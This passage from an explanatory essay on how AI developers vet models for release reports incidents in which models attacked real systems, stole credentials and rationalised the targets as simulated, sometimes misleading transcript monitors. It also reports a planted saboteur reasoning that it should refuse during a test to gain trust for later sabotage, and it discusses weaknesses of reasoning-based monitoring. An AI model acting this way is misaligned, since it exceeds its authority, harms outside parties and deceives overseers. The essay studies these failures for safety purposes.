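| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious package to the main public store of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database | It kept attacking when investigators made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Its activations weakly suggested that it was less sure than it claimed |
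| An unreleased research model | Broke into outsiders' accounts, then stopped on realising that they were real | In most reruns it continued the attack. Its activations weakly suggested that it had rationalised evidence in order to go on |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target | It knew that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when it saw clues that nobody had authorised this |

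Anthropic first described these cases as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. After a fuller investigation, it concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. Separate copies of the model were much more likely to recognise that the system was real when investigators showed them the same outputs without the preceding context. Mythos 5 was also more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer. A Jesuit superior hearing an account of conscience has the same difficulty with a man who has convinced himself of what he wants to believe.

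Interpretability contributed two weak suggestions to this inquiry, and edited reruns contributed most of the rest. Neither revealed a root cause in the training.

In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Reuters account of a Wall Street Journal report. A failed test is better evidence than a passed one, because a model faking trustworthiness has few reasons to exceed its authority in what it identifies as a test. So OpenAI could act on this result without knowing why the model exceeded its scope.

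### Copies, resets and replays

Because a model remembers nothing of earlier runs, an investigator can return it to any point in a transcript, change one piece of evidence and see how the model responds. The research model stopped when it realised that its target was real. A security officer who had seen an employee do this would count it strongly in the employee's favour, but the reruns showed that the model had probably stopped by luck. An employee would remember the first temptation, so nobody can repeat it under the same conditions to find out how often he would resist.

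Anthropic also built simulations of the Mythos 5 incident to compare models. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true. The 30% may therefore overstate the danger, or the newer models may have been making the same excuse that Mythos 5 had made on real systems.

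Models find tests harder to recognise when the tests replay real work. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute had models act as research assistants in a simulated AI company and checked whether they sabotaged safety research. The models couldn't reliably tell real tasks replayed through the institute's testing software from the originals, though they could partly recognise the safety scenarios that the software generated. The institute found no sabotage by three Claude models, but warns that a sophisticated model might sabotage research only when confident of success.

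Monitored use also covers far more responses than an audit can. In the internal use of Mythos Preview, fewer than one response in 500,000 showed dishonesty about a reckless action or an attempt to make one harder to notice. An audit of 2,100 transcripts with 100 responses each, all drawn from ordinary use, would have at most about a one-in-three chance of including such a response. Auditors deliberately look for trouble, so they should do better, but the figure explains why Anthropic relied so heavily on monitored use. After the incidents, it searched 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first pass flagged. The search found the four known incidents again, which is some evidence that it would have found others like them, and it found nothing else as bad.

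### Why written reasoning is becoming a weaker check

Some of the best behavioural evidence comes from the reasoning a model writes before it acts. In the January audit, a fictional employee pressed one of the saboteurs to release a model outside the company without authorisation. The saboteur refused, as an honest model should, but it had reasoned that if this was a test, refusing would build trust and give it more freedom to sabotage later. An auditor who saw only the refusal would have counted it in the model's favour.

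As the developers' findings on Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra suggest, they can rely on this evidence less than they could.

Even in April, Anthropic had little confidence that any leading model's written reasoning was complete. It claimed only that a model can't work through a long chain of steps about something without mentioning it in its written reasoning, so complicated covert plans should leave traces there. To check for hidden codes, it replaced Mythos Preview's reasoning on mathematics problems with paraphrases, and the model did just as well. But this claim gives developers less assurance as models become able to do more in one unwritten step, and a model may not need a written plan to deliberately do slightly worse on a task.

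Training can damage this check, as it can damage a probe, if a model's reward depends on what its reasoning contains. Anthropic tries to keep the reasoning out of its rewards, but a technical error exposed the reasoning to the programs that assign rewards in about 8% of Mythos Preview's episodes of reinforcement learning, the part of training that works by trial and reward. The company doesn't know how much this changed the model. For Fable 5 and Mythos 5 it put the figure at 2.7% or more, according to a news report carried by Webull, and it aims to get below 0.1%.

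Mythos Preview may also have inherited a tendency to keep its reasoning presentable. Early in its training, it learned from transcripts written by earlier Claude models. Those had learned from still earlier ones, going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. The tendency could be passed on this way without anyone choosing it, and it would make each successor harder to check.

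Monitors that read a model's reasoning can also be misled by it. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the summer's incidents, those that review transcripts afterwards would have missed Mythos 5's behaviour, because the model's reasoning led them to classify the systems as simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably.

Anthropic tries to protect its other checks by keeping them out of training. When staff find a fault through an audit or monitor, they build a small separate test that reproduces it and train the model on a third dataset that differs from both. thezvi doubts that this is enough, since a developer who knows what it will measure tends to optimize for it, even without training on it directly.

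### How far these files support a decision to release

Developers now have more evidence about a candidate model than any human institution described here has about its candidates. This includes training records, thousands of staged scenarios, millions of transcripts of real work and some measurements of the model's activations. Nearly all of this evidence still concerns conduct, and AI models review much of it. Because Claude models graded Mythos Preview, Anthropic's researchers spent tens of hours reviewing transcripts themselves and saw no sign that the graders were hiding its bad behavior.

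A model with a fault can still pass its tests if the fault appears only in circumstances that no test creates, as with the memory file, or if the model recognises that it is being tested. The incidents revealed a third way, in which a model persuades itself and its monitors that its harmful actions are harmless.

Planted saboteurs provide ground truth only about faults that researchers thought of planting, while the incidents provide it about real faults, but only where someone looked. The Opus 4.6 incident took place in January 2026 and was in Anthropic's records, still unnoticed, when the company made its case for that model in February.

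Anthropic doesn't claim that its verdicts extend to more capable models, and it expects to redo the analysis for new training runs that could change the result. Even for one model, a verdict depends on how people use it, since a new tool could bring out a fault that earlier use never triggered. Anthropic released Mythos Preview to its own staff first and then to a few customers, which let it watch the model as the model's freedom gradually increased, much as temporary vows let superiors watch a new member at ordinary work. But staff were already relying on the model when its worst conduct appeared, and by then it had enough access to do damage.
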